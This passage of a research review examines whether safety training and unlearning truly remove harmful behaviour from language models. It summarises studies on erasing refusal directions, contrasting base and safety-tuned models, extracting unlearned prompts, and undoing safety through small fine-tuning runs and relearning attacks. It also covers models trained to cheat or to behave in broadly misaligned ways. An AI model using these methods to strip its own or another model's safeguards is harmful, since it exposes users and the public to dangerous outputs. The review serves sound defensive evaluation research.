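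Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight open-weight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, using five attacks. Four of the attacks edit the weights to remove refusal, and the fifth is prefilling. A classifier scored the harm in the answers from 0 to 1. A broken model also scores as harmless, so the researchers combined safety with measures of whether answers were coherent and to the point, whether the model still answered harmless questions, and how much general knowledge it kept.

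| Average over eight models | No defence | INSEP | Best of the six rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, averaged over attacks (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Combined score, average attack (higher is better) | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Combined score, strongest attack (higher is better) | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

The combined score is necessary because one rival reduced harm to 0.003 on Llama-3.2-1B, below INSEP's figure, but left a model that refused 86% of harmless test questions. INSEP scored worse than a rival only on Mistral-7B under the strongest attack, at 0.56 to 0.58.

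INSEP can also make models refuse more harmless questions. The defended Phi-4 refused about 22% of the harmless questions in tests designed to provoke needless refusals, while no undefended model refused more than about 10%. On Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose only from about 5% to 6%, and general knowledge didn't decline.

The defence also protects only the last position in the prompt, where most attackers look for the direction. When the attacker could choose among the last five positions on Llama-3.2-1B, the worst-case harm rose to 0.33. Training for longer and covering all five positions reduced it to 0.13. INSEP did almost nothing against an adversary who retrains the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the defended Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.72 and the undefended one 0.73.

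### Separability is not quite the weak point

INSEP's success suggests that aligned models are vulnerable because harmful and harmless requests are separable along the refusal direction in particular. When the researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the term that makes the two groups overlap, harm under the standard attack rose from 0.05 to 0.38. The defended model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, but not along the refusal direction.

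The researchers measured this by how often a randomly chosen harmful request lies further along a direction than a randomly chosen harmless one. A direction that doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones scores 0.5. They compared the refusal direction with one that accounts for how activations vary within each group, then attacked Llama-3.2-1B along both.

| Llama-3.2-1B | Separation | Harm after removal |
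|---|---|---|
| Undefended, refusal direction | 0.997 | 0.54 |
| Undefended, alternative direction | 1.000 | 0.40 |
| INSEP, refusal direction | 0.488 | 0.03 |
| INSEP, alternative direction | 0.999 | 0.04 |

Even in the undefended model, removing the direction that better separated the two groups of requests worked less well than removing the other. That first direction also separated the groups in the network's first layer, before the model could have computed whether to refuse, so it probably reflects what the requests are about. After INSEP training, removing it had almost no effect.

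The vulnerability therefore arises because refusal depends on one direction that anyone with the weights can estimate by averaging. A model can distinguish good from bad just as sharply without making refusal depend on such a direction. This counts against the strong form of the alignment paradox, which holds that a sharper distinction is itself the danger. It also shows that more suppression can make the marker less useful to an adversary.

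Brugere and colleagues began with finished assistants, so their measurements don't show how much of the original separation came from ordinary safety training. To test that, someone would have to compute *d* in models with and without safety training, keeping instruction tuning the same, and compare how well the same edit works in each.

The defence may also be weaker than it looks. The attackers' prompts came largely from the same public collections as the training prompts, although a check on Llama-3.2-1B with a separate collection found similarly low harm. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an adversary who searches the defended model again for whatever direction now carries refusal, and they don't claim that INSEP would stop one.

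### When a clear marker helps the developer

A developer can restore refusal using the same direction that an adversary can use to remove it. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) did this with a chat version of Llama 2 7B that had become less safe after further training on medical text. Putting the original refusal direction back into the weights of one layer cut the success rate of an automated search for adversarial prompts from 31% to 4%. The rate fell from 18.4% to 10.8% on another set of adversarial requests, but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% on a third.

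Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that separability can help. They suspected that filtering toxic text out of the training data makes toxicity harder to control later. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some concepts must share directions. In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve features, the features that appeared rarely in training overlapped most with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. If toxicity shares a direction with something useful, suppressing toxicity damages the useful concept too.

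Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an internet forum notorious for abuse. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from a model's internal activations slightly more accurately when its training data included 4chan text. The researchers suppressed toxicity by pushing the activations away from it as the model generated text, and measured how much this raised the model's loss, which is its error in predicting general text.

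| Olmo-1B | Toxicity score, clean data (loss) | Toxicity score, 10% toxic data (loss) |
|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |

The model trained with toxic data was more toxic than the clean model at first, but less toxic after detoxification. Weak steering made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model, with much less damage. After ordinary preference training, the toxicity score was 27.5 for the model with 10% toxic data and 38.9 for the clean model. After supervised fine-tuning, the difference was small, with scores of 37.6 and 39.3. The advantage shrank when 4chan made up more than about a tenth to a sixth of the data, depending on the method.

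If clear separation mainly helped adversaries, the model trained on toxic data should have been easier to attack. Li and colleagues tested this on 200 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for adversarial prompts with access to the model's weights.

| Success of adversarial prompts | No steering | Strong steering |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 80% | 46% |
| 10% toxic data | 82% | 38.5% |

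In both models, suppression roughly halved the attack's success rate. This compares each model before and after suppression under the same kind of attack, so it is evidence against the claim that suppression makes bad outputs easier to elicit. The evidence that toxic data added robustness is weaker. The gap between 46% and 38.5% is 15 requests out of 200, which chance could explain. Strong steering also damaged the model trained on toxic data more than the other model, and a damaged model may give fewer harmful answers because it writes worse.

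The separation in this study came from pretraining, not suppression, so the study shows that a sharper internal distinction can help a developer, but not that safety training sharpens it. The study also tested steering only away from toxicity. An adversary with the weights could turn the steering off or steer toward toxicity instead, and a cleaner direction might make that easier too.

### The contrast between two models

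The strongest evidence that suppression makes bad outputs easier to elicit than before involves adversaries who have both a base model and its safety-trained version. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Emulated Disalignment* that the contrast between the two can yield more harm than the base model alone. Under ideal reward training, the trained model's probability for an answer, divided by the starting model's, indicates how highly the training rewarded that answer. Someone with both models can therefore work out what the developer was discouraging, even without seeing the reward model.

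Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of open models, all with 7 billion parameters. They tested each method on harmless and harmful queries from three datasets, and two automatic classifiers judged the replies. A control applied the same idea using only the earlier model, so it contained no information from safety training. The table gives the share of replies judged harmful. The first two columns are for single models instructed to behave maliciously.

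| Family | Safety-trained model | Earlier model | Control, earlier model only | Contrast between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

The contrast raised the average harmful share across the four families from 21% to 38%, which the paper describes as doubling the harmfulness of pretrained models. The control reached 30%, so about half of the increase did not depend on the safety-trained model.

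The rest is also less useful to an adversary than it appears. The contrast beat the control by about 8 to 17 percentage points on harmless queries, but by only about 3 to 8 points, depending on the family, on harmful ones. Much of the extra harm therefore came from harmful replies to harmless questions, which are little use to someone who wants help with a crime. The classifiers also didn't measure whether the harmful text was accurate or competent.

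The Alpaca pair is the fairest comparison because Alpaca already had instruction tuning, without safety guidelines, before other developers made the safety-trained version. Instruction tuning therefore can't easily explain the difference between the two models. The safety-trained model added about 10 points overall, but only about 3 on harmful queries.

Zhou and colleagues also trained models on the same preference data at seven strengths. Over most of the range, the safer the model was, the more harmful the contrast's output became, as we would expect if suppression makes bad outputs easier to elicit than before. This pattern did not hold at the greatest strength, where the contrast tended to produce replies too short to contain much harm.

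These results support a limited version of the claim. Releasing a safety-trained model gave someone who already had the base model a somewhat better source of harmful text than the base model alone. The safety-trained model was not itself easier to misuse, since Llama 2's chat version gave harmful replies about a tenth as often as its base model under the same malicious instruction. The adversary also needs the full next-word probabilities of both models, which in practice means open weights. A company that offers only the finished assistant and returns only text doesn't provide these probabilities.

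### Refusals that reveal the secret's subject

An adversary who can only read replies may still find a marker if the refusals stand out. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, showed this in September for models that developers had trained to withhold particular facts. The adversary in their attack doesn't know which question the model has unlearned, and looks for unusual refusals using ordinary text access and a set of questions that the developer had not targeted. Earlier attacks usually assumed that the adversary knew the question and wanted the answer.

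The researchers tested three unlearning methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In each of three datasets, they chose a person, company or other entity (or a pair of them) and made the model unlearn some of the facts about it. The attack identified the right entity in every run.

| Dataset | Forgotten questions reconstructed | Reconstructed questions that were correct | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
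| DUSK | 86% | 68% | 500 |
| PISTOL | 95% | 66% | 1,000 |
| TOFU | 87% | 58% | 5,000 |

The attack worked even when the answers were well suppressed. With one suppression method on PISTOL, the model's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, but the attack still reconstructed 96% of the questions.

An attacker who reconstructs the question learns that a developer wanted something hidden, but the attack doesn't show whether the model still contains the answer. The claims about persistence and easy recovery concern the answer. Sometimes the question alone is damaging enough. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. If the assistant refuses to answer a question about that patient's treatment but answers similar questions about other people, the refusal reveals the link.

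This is the clearest case of suppression creating a new signal. The original model answered these questions like any others, so its replies couldn't have shown which ones a developer would later remove. But the signal only makes it easier to discover what the developer did, not to get the model to answer as it did before.

Two of the three unlearning methods taught the model to avoid the forgotten answers, and this avoidance spread to neighbouring topics. Against these methods, the attack reconstructed 94% to 97% of the questions, but with many false alarms. The third method, LUNAR, steers the model towards the state it is in when it doesn't know something. Against LUNAR, the attack reconstructed 78% of the questions, and 80% of its reconstructions were correct. Even retraining from scratch might not hide the subject completely, because a model that can answer a question about everyone except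 one person still has a noticeable gap.

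## What fine-tuning attacks show, and what they do not

In a fine-tuning attack, someone with a model's weights, or with access to a training service, trains the model further, and suppressed behaviour returns. The attacker does not need a cue, a prefilled opening or an internal marker. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing models against such attacks, reports that the best models with public weights trail the best closed ones by only several months, so models with new abilities are soon available to people who can retrain them. The attacks often need very little data, which many writers take as proof that the behaviour was in the model all along.

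### From quick recovery to hidden presence

A fine-tuning attack shows that a suppressed model still had the behaviour if three things are true: the model almost never showed the behaviour before the attack, a little further training restored it, and so little training could not have taught it to a model that lacked it. Researchers routinely measure the first two, but few test the third by training a model that lacks the behaviour on the same data.

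Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that large networks can fit almost any training data, even examples with random labels. With enough data, anyone can train almost any behaviour into a model, so a successful attack is evidence only to the extent that it needs little data. Ten examples would be far too few to teach a model chemistry, but they might be plenty to teach it to do whatever the user asks.

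The missing control is a model that never had the behaviour, trained on the same data with the same settings. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", notes that suppressing a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model will match this control.

With the control in hand, we can compute a relearning advantage, which is how much faster the suppressed model regains the behaviour than the model that never had it:

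relearning advantage = *N*(never) / *N*(suppressed)

Each *N* is the number of training examples the model needs to reach a chosen rate of bad behaviour. The figures below are invented. In each case, the suppressed model reaches 30% after 200 examples.

| Invented case | Examples needed by the model that never had the behaviour | Relearning advantage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 10 |
| B | 220 | 1.1 |
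| C | 100 | 0.5 |

Someone who tested only the suppressed model would report the same alarming result in all three cases, but only case A is good evidence that the behaviour persisted. In case B, both models learned the behaviour from the data almost equally fast, and in case C the suppressed model learned it more slowly than a model that had never misbehaved. The two models should also show the behaviour at about the same rate before fine-tuning, since one that begins at 5% has a head start over one that begins at zero.

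### Ten examples, then one

A 2023 study by Qi and colleagues made fine-tuning attacks widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, through the company's fine-tuning service, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, whose weights are public. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests that did not overlap with the training data. GPT-4 scored the answers for harm, and the table shows the share that received the highest score.

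| Further training on | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca, harmless instructions | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly, harmless instructions | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers used both before and after fine-tuning. The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five training steps.

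This study has no control model that never had the behaviour, but the harmless datasets partly make up for that. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary requests with helpful answers. They can't have taught the models how to commit the crimes in the test, so the models must have kept that knowledge through safety training. It is harder to say whether a willingness to help with crimes also survived, because training on helpful answers may have created it.

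In February 2026, *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues) reduced the training data to one fairly mild harmful request, with no example answer. The paper tested this attack on 15 open-weight models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Before the attack, GPT-OSS-20B complied with 13% of the requests in Sorry-Bench, a test that covers 44 kinds of harm. Afterwards it complied with 93%, including most requests involving kinds of harm far removed from the one in training. On a different test, StrongREJECT, its compliance rate rose from zero to only 46%. The attacked models' general abilities usually stayed within a few percent of their original level.

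The phrase "one request" understates the attack, because the training used a second model's judgements of many answers to that request. But the attacked model wrote all those answers itself, so the training could only raise the probability of answers the model could already write. That makes this attack better evidence that the ability survived than one that supplies harmful answers to copy.

The attack also lowered Gemma 3 12B's ratings of how harmful requests were. On a scale from 0 to 9, its average rating for 100 requests fell from 7.97 to 5.96, and 93 of the 100 ratings fell. So the new training changed how the model judged requests, or at least how it reported its judgement. It did more than switch off refusal and uncover an older, unchanged model.

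Training a safety-tuned version of the image generator Stable Diffusion on 200 sexual prompts raised its rate of harmful images on other sexual prompts from 56% to nearly 90%, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on violent and disturbing prompts. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that removing a language model's alignment often works like a switch that exposes abilities from pretraining, whereas the image model may have lacked some of the concepts and would have had to learn them. Microsoft, where the researchers work, writes in a blog post that it does not consider current alignment methods ineffective, but that later training weakens them more easily than many teams assume.

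### Does deeper safety training wear off faster?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, come closest to saying that suppression helps an adversary who can fine-tune. They report that the more deeply developers align a model, the faster it returns towards its pretrained behaviour when someone trains it in reverse. According to the summary of these experiments in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), models trained on a larger amount of aligned data behaved better at first but deteriorated faster, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

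They explain this by treating a model as a compressed copy of its training data. When new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining uses far more data than alignment does. If it used a thousand times as much, the model's fit to the alignment data would worsen a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

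Fine-tuning can undo safety training quickly without making bad outputs easier to elicit than they were before that training. Suppose one model gives safe answers 95% of the time and loses 10 points with each batch of bad data, while another starts at 80% and loses 5. After three batches both stand at 65%, and after four the more heavily trained model is worse. That would be a real disadvantage of the extra training. But Ji and colleagues also find that the decline slows sharply once a model is back near its pretrained behaviour, so the adversary has to fine-tune the model just to get roughly what the pretrained model already did. This supports the view that safety training is superficial, but it doesn't show that suppressing the behaviour made it easier to elicit than before.

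Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a more detailed account. They derive a formula for how a step of supervised fine-tuning changes *S*, the probability that an answer ends up safe. In the simplest version, in which training on one word does not affect the others, the change at a given point in the answer is proportional to

*S*(1 − *S*) × [ Σ (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ − *S* Σ *a*ᵢ² + (1 − *S*) Σ *b*ᵢ² ]

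Here *a*ᵢ is the probability of word *i* among safe answers, *b*ᵢ is its probability among unsafe answers, and *p*ᵢ is its frequency in the new training data. The sum with *p* is the effect of the new data. The squared terms depend only on the model's current probabilities, and they push a mostly safe model back towards unsafe answers.

The squares measure how narrow those habits are. Suppose a hypothetical model has *S* at 0.95, its unsafe answers are spread thinly over many words, and the new data favors neither safe nor unsafe answers. If all its safe answers open with the same word, Σ *a*ᵢ² is 1 and the bracket is about −0.95. If they open with ten different words equally often, the sum is 0.1 and the bracket is about −0.095, so safety erodes a tenth as fast. Real refusals are nearly all alike, which may partly explain why harmless data erodes them.

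The experimental results are consistent with this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models on safe answers that ranged from one fixed template to many styles. At the same safety rate, the models trained on less varied answers lost their safety faster during later fine-tuning, even when the new data was harmless. Nobody can measure the terms of the formula in a model of this size, so these results test only the direction of its predictions.

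Their other experiment comes close to measuring a relearning advantage. The researchers trained models on misaligned answers for different lengths of time, then on benign answers. They took the versions whose misalignment had returned to about its original rate and trained them on the misaligned answers again. Models with a longer first exposure relapsed faster. All of them started from nearly the same rate, so a head start can't explain this, and it suggests that the first training left a trace that ordinary tests did not detect. The same thing happened with safe answers, and with positive and negative film reviews. A developer can therefore also restore lost safety faster, and the trace looks like a normal consequence of fine-tuning that isn't specific to bad behaviour.

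### Two models taught to misbehave

The most thorough test of how long suppression lasts comes from He and colleagues, whose cheating model appeared at the start of this report. They built two kinds of misbehaving model so they would know exactly what they were suppressing and where it came from.

The narrow kind cheats only when a question contains a planted hint. To produce the broad kind, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, which made it misbehave in unrelated conversations (emergent misalignment). Across eight open-ended questions, 29.5% of its answers were misaligned.

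They then tried several ways of suppressing each behaviour. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the cheating model on 1,000 questions that included hints but were answered honestly, and the broad model on 500 safe answers to general questions. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Gradient ascent, a common unlearning method, trains the model to get worse at predicting the bad examples.

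The researchers' own method, PEARL, also trains the model to recover after a bad start. They collect bad answers from the misbehaving model, cut them off at random points, and have the model being trained continue from there as well as from the plain prompt. The reward depends only on what the model writes after the cut. The study of shallow alignment found that this kind of training, on answers that begin badly, was missing. Another method, Prefix-SFT, uses the same cut-off answers but trains the model to imitate a fixed correction.

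Finally, the researchers trained the suppressed models again, either on the data that had caused the misbehaviour or on 6,000 worked solutions in mathematics and coding. They used the second set to imitate a customer who only wants a model that reasons better.

The table gives the broad model's rate of misaligned answers after renewed training on insecure code.

| Suppression method | No further training | 2,000 bad examples | 18,000 bad examples |
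|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6% | 5.1% | 12.5% |
| GRPO | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

Two models that misbehave about equally rarely can differ greatly in how well they withstand fine-tuning on bad examples. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning and GRPO started with similar rates of misbehavior, but after 18,000 bad examples one misbehaved more than twice as often as the other. On a separate set of 48 questions, the rate for Prefix-SFT rose from 1.2% to 12.5%, while the rate for PEARL rose from 1.6% to 2.0%. A developer who compared only the starting rates would have chosen Prefix-SFT, the less durable of the two.

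The model that judged the answers also supplied PEARL's reward, so PEARL might have learned only to produce answers that this model scores well. He and colleagues checked with three other judges, and PEARL stayed at or below 1.4% with each. PEARL also trains on up to three times as many answers as GRPO. With the same number, GRPO reached 1.5% after 18,000 bad examples, compared with 0.1% for the matching version of PEARL.

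Suppression of the cheating model proved less durable. The figures are for GPT-OSS-20B.

| Suppression method | No further training | 500 cheating examples | 2,000 cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Every method still looked fairly sound after 500 examples, so a test that stopped there would have missed the later collapse. PEARL again did best, and its final rate was still below the released model's 26.1%.

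PEARL's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. Both were at about 7.5% after 500 cheating examples, and ordinary fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary fine-tuning data, which targeted the hints directly. When a developer knows exactly what triggers a fault, training on plain examples of the right response may be enough.

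Training on the mathematics and coding solutions did less damage. It raised cheating from 5.9% to 11.1% in the GPT-OSS-20B model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning, and from 2.0% to 4.1% in the one suppressed by PEARL. It did not bring back the broad misalignment, which fell from 3.6% to 0.9% in the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning. The harmless data in the 2023 attacks affected refusals much more, so how well suppression survives ordinary retraining depends on the behaviour.

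These results all come from further training at settings the researchers chose. When they raised the learning rate fivefold, every method degraded substantially on the cheating task after 2,000 examples. An adversary could look for such settings.

### The control that the paper doesn't discuss

The rebound from 3.8% to 14.8% looks like the return of a hidden fault, but testing that requires knowing what the same insecure code does to a model that never had the fault. He et al. don't discuss this comparison, but a row labelled "Base" in an appendix appears to supply it. The row's starting alignment score matches the one they give for the released GPT-OSS-20B. Its final rate, after as many examples as the misbehaving model originally received, is close to that model's 29.5%.

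| GPT-OSS-20B | No further training | 2,000 bad examples | 18,000 bad examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, never misaligned | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Misaligned, then ordinary fine-tuning | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Misaligned, then trained to recognise its own writing | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |

The released model learned the misalignment much faster than the suppressed model relearned it, passing 13% within 2,000 examples, while the model suppressed by ordinary fine-tuning needed between 12,000 and 18,000. That is a relearning advantage of between 0.11 and 0.17, where any value below 1 is a disadvantage. The rebound is therefore no evidence that the misalignment survived suppression, because the data was enough to teach it from scratch.

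The comparison also does not show that the misalignment was gone. The suppressed model had been trained on 500 safe answers that the released model never saw, and these may have slowed its relapse more than any hidden trace of misalignment sped it up. A better control would train the released model on the same 500 answers before the insecure code. The last row of the table helps somewhat, because that suppression method included no safety training. The resulting model relapsed about as fast as the released model became misaligned. But the method left it with much worse average alignment scores, so the two models did not start at the same level.

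These results are compatible with those of Huang and colleagues. In their relapse experiment, all the models went through misaligned and then benign training, and only the length of the misaligned stage varied, which isolates the effect of the trace. The table from He and colleagues shows the combined effect of the trace and whatever protection the suppression added, so a trace can be present but too weak to outweigh good safety training.

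There is no such row for the cheating model, so nobody can say whether the rise to 35.5% was recovery or fresh learning.

Neither experiment suggests that suppression made the behaviour easier to elicit. Before suppression, both models misbehaved often without needing any additional bad examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, 18,000 bad examples for the broad model and 2,000 for the cheating model restored only about half of the original rate. Refusals follow the same pattern. The Llama 2 7B base model answered most harmful requests without extra training, so ten examples, though very few, is still more than it took before the model was trained to refuse.

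### Why this says little about prompts

Fine-tuning attacks are good evidence that anyone who holds a model's weights can recover bad outputs with little further training. For customers of a fine-tuning service, the difficulty depends partly on the company, which can screen their data or add safe examples of its own. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples into their 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still well above the 1.8% measured before fine-tuning.

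Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, while an adversary who can only send prompts has to work with the weights as they are. A model can therefore be hard to attack with prompts but easy to attack by fine-tuning, as Llama 2 7B Chat was. It was one of the models in Meade and colleagues' study on which 100 steps of automated search for an adversarial trigger had no effect, yet five steps of training on harmful examples made it answer half of all harmful requests.

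Che and colleagues found that the success of some attacks on weights and activations correlates with the success of prompt attacks that the testers had held back. A developer can therefore use fine-tuning attacks as a rough warning that a model may be vulnerable to prompts nobody has found yet. But a correlation across models can't be used to work out how many prompts are equivalent to ten training examples.

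Prompt attackers may also benefit when somebody else does the fine-tuning. Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Misalignment*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on various datasets and then ran three automated searches for adversarial prompts against each version. The searches succeeded 18.8% of the time on the original model and between 42.5% and 61.7% after training on harmful data. After training on general instructions, engineering, law or cybersecurity, they succeeded between 20.0% and 21.7% of the time, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

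## Unlearning, relearning and attempts at real removal

Refusal training teaches a model not to use certain abilities but leaves them in place. Unlearning is meant to remove an ability, so that an adversary who gets past the refusals still can't elicit it. Au and colleagues showed that an adversary can work out which questions a developer has made a model forget. This doesn't establish whether the answers are still in the network, which researchers have better ways to test for facts than for most other behaviour.

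### How unlearning methods work

The developer starts with two collections of text, a forget set that covers the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that covers what the model should keep. The oldest approach, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the forget set. On its own this soon ruins the model, so a common version, gradient difference, minimises a combined quantity:

loss = −*L*(forget) + α · *L*(retain)

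The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the forget set, and α sets how strongly the second term protects everything else.

Another family of methods scrambles the model's internal representations. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, pushes the activations in some layers towards a random direction on text from the forget set, and keeps them close to their original values on the retain set. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, pushes the activations on unwanted text towards being at right angles to their original values.

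Researchers often measure the result with WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Each question has four options, so a model without this knowledge scores about 25%. A model that still has the facts in its weights will also score about 25% if disrupted activations keep it from retrieving them. In that case, someone may still be able to recover the facts.

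Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define the difference exactly. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let *Y* be the answer, θ the weights after training, and *U*(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

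where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the organisation had been founded in 1949 and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should look no different, apart from the random variation between any two training runs. Nobody can compute this for a real network, so Deeb and Roger designed an attack to estimate it.

### Recovering one fact by retraining on others

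The obvious attack is to train the model on the forgotten material and see how fast the knowledge returns. As with the fine-tuning attacks on misaligned models, fast relearning may only mean that the material is easy to learn. Deeb and Roger avoid this problem by choosing facts that don't help anyone guess the others and dividing them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*. The developer unlearns both groups, then the attacker retrains the model on *T* and tests it on *V*.

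Retraining on the year of one event can't teach a model the year of an unrelated event. So if retraining raises accuracy on *V*, the facts in *V* must already have been in the weights, and the retraining only undid whatever was blocking them. To check that the facts were independent, the researchers paired random names with random birthdays. They then took a model that had never seen any of these pairs and retrained it on part of the list. Its accuracy on the rest never exceeded 31.2%.

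Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts were the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from unrelated subjects, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The researchers tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and kept only the models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on other material. They reported a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on *V* after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For everything the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%.

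That figure slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing contributes to both accuracies. If the original model scored 70%, a model with no knowledge left would still have a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that about 81% of the accuracy above chance had returned. Even when RMU was made strong enough to lower accuracy on the retain set to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten years.

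The results were different for the made-up birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%, about what would be expected from a model with no knowledge of them. After RMU it was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. A fault that researchers train into a model and then suppress, as He and colleagues did with their cheating model, may therefore be easier to remove than one acquired in pretraining.

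A high recovery rate is strong evidence for the persistence claim, but a low one is weaker evidence against it. A method might hide each fact in a different way, so that recovering some doesn't recover the rest. The researchers tried to build such a case by training birthdays into the first half of a network's layers, then unlearning some of them by changing only the second half, while protecting other birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from about 98% to 35%, but retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%, so the test still detected the hidden facts. The test can't be applied to a skill such as programming, because learning some parts of the skill helps a model learn the others.

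### Undone in sixteen steps

Che and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, using five attacks through the prompt and six that altered the activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP for the original model and five of the methods. TAR is designed to resist tampering, and ELM edits out a concept.

| Version of Llama 3 8B Instruct | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
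|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Che and colleagues didn't attack a model that had never learned the biology, but 64 passages can hardly teach the answers to more than a thousand questions. TAR resisted the attacks, but only by damaging the model so badly that its writing was often not fluent.

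The knowledge therefore persisted, and an adversary with the weights could recover it easily. An adversary limited to prompts recovered much less. Automated prompt attacks added only 2 points to the score of the model with representation rerouting, though Deeb and Roger point out that hand-written jailbreaks have done better against RMU than automated ones. No unlearned model in the table scored higher than the original under the same class of attack, so the table doesn't support the claim that suppression makes the knowledge easier to reach.

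The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models in the study, and at least as well as secret prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of them. This is useful to developers who never release their weights, because if their own fine-tuning fails to bring the knowledge back, prompts will probably fail too.

### Residual knowledge since then

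Work published in 2026 has mostly confirmed these findings with newer methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few forgotten or related samples fully restored the knowledge, whereas fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not. It also found that attacks using biology material brought back forgotten knowledge of cybersecurity. Biology material doesn't teach cybersecurity, so this was in effect another independent-facts test, which the unlearned models failed.

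An unlearned model can appear to resist relearning simply because it is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same relearning attack on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version treated with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy, and one treated with a variant of RMU regained 30. Some others regained little, but their general behaviour had already collapsed, so judging by recovered accuracy alone would have ranked these broken models as the safest.

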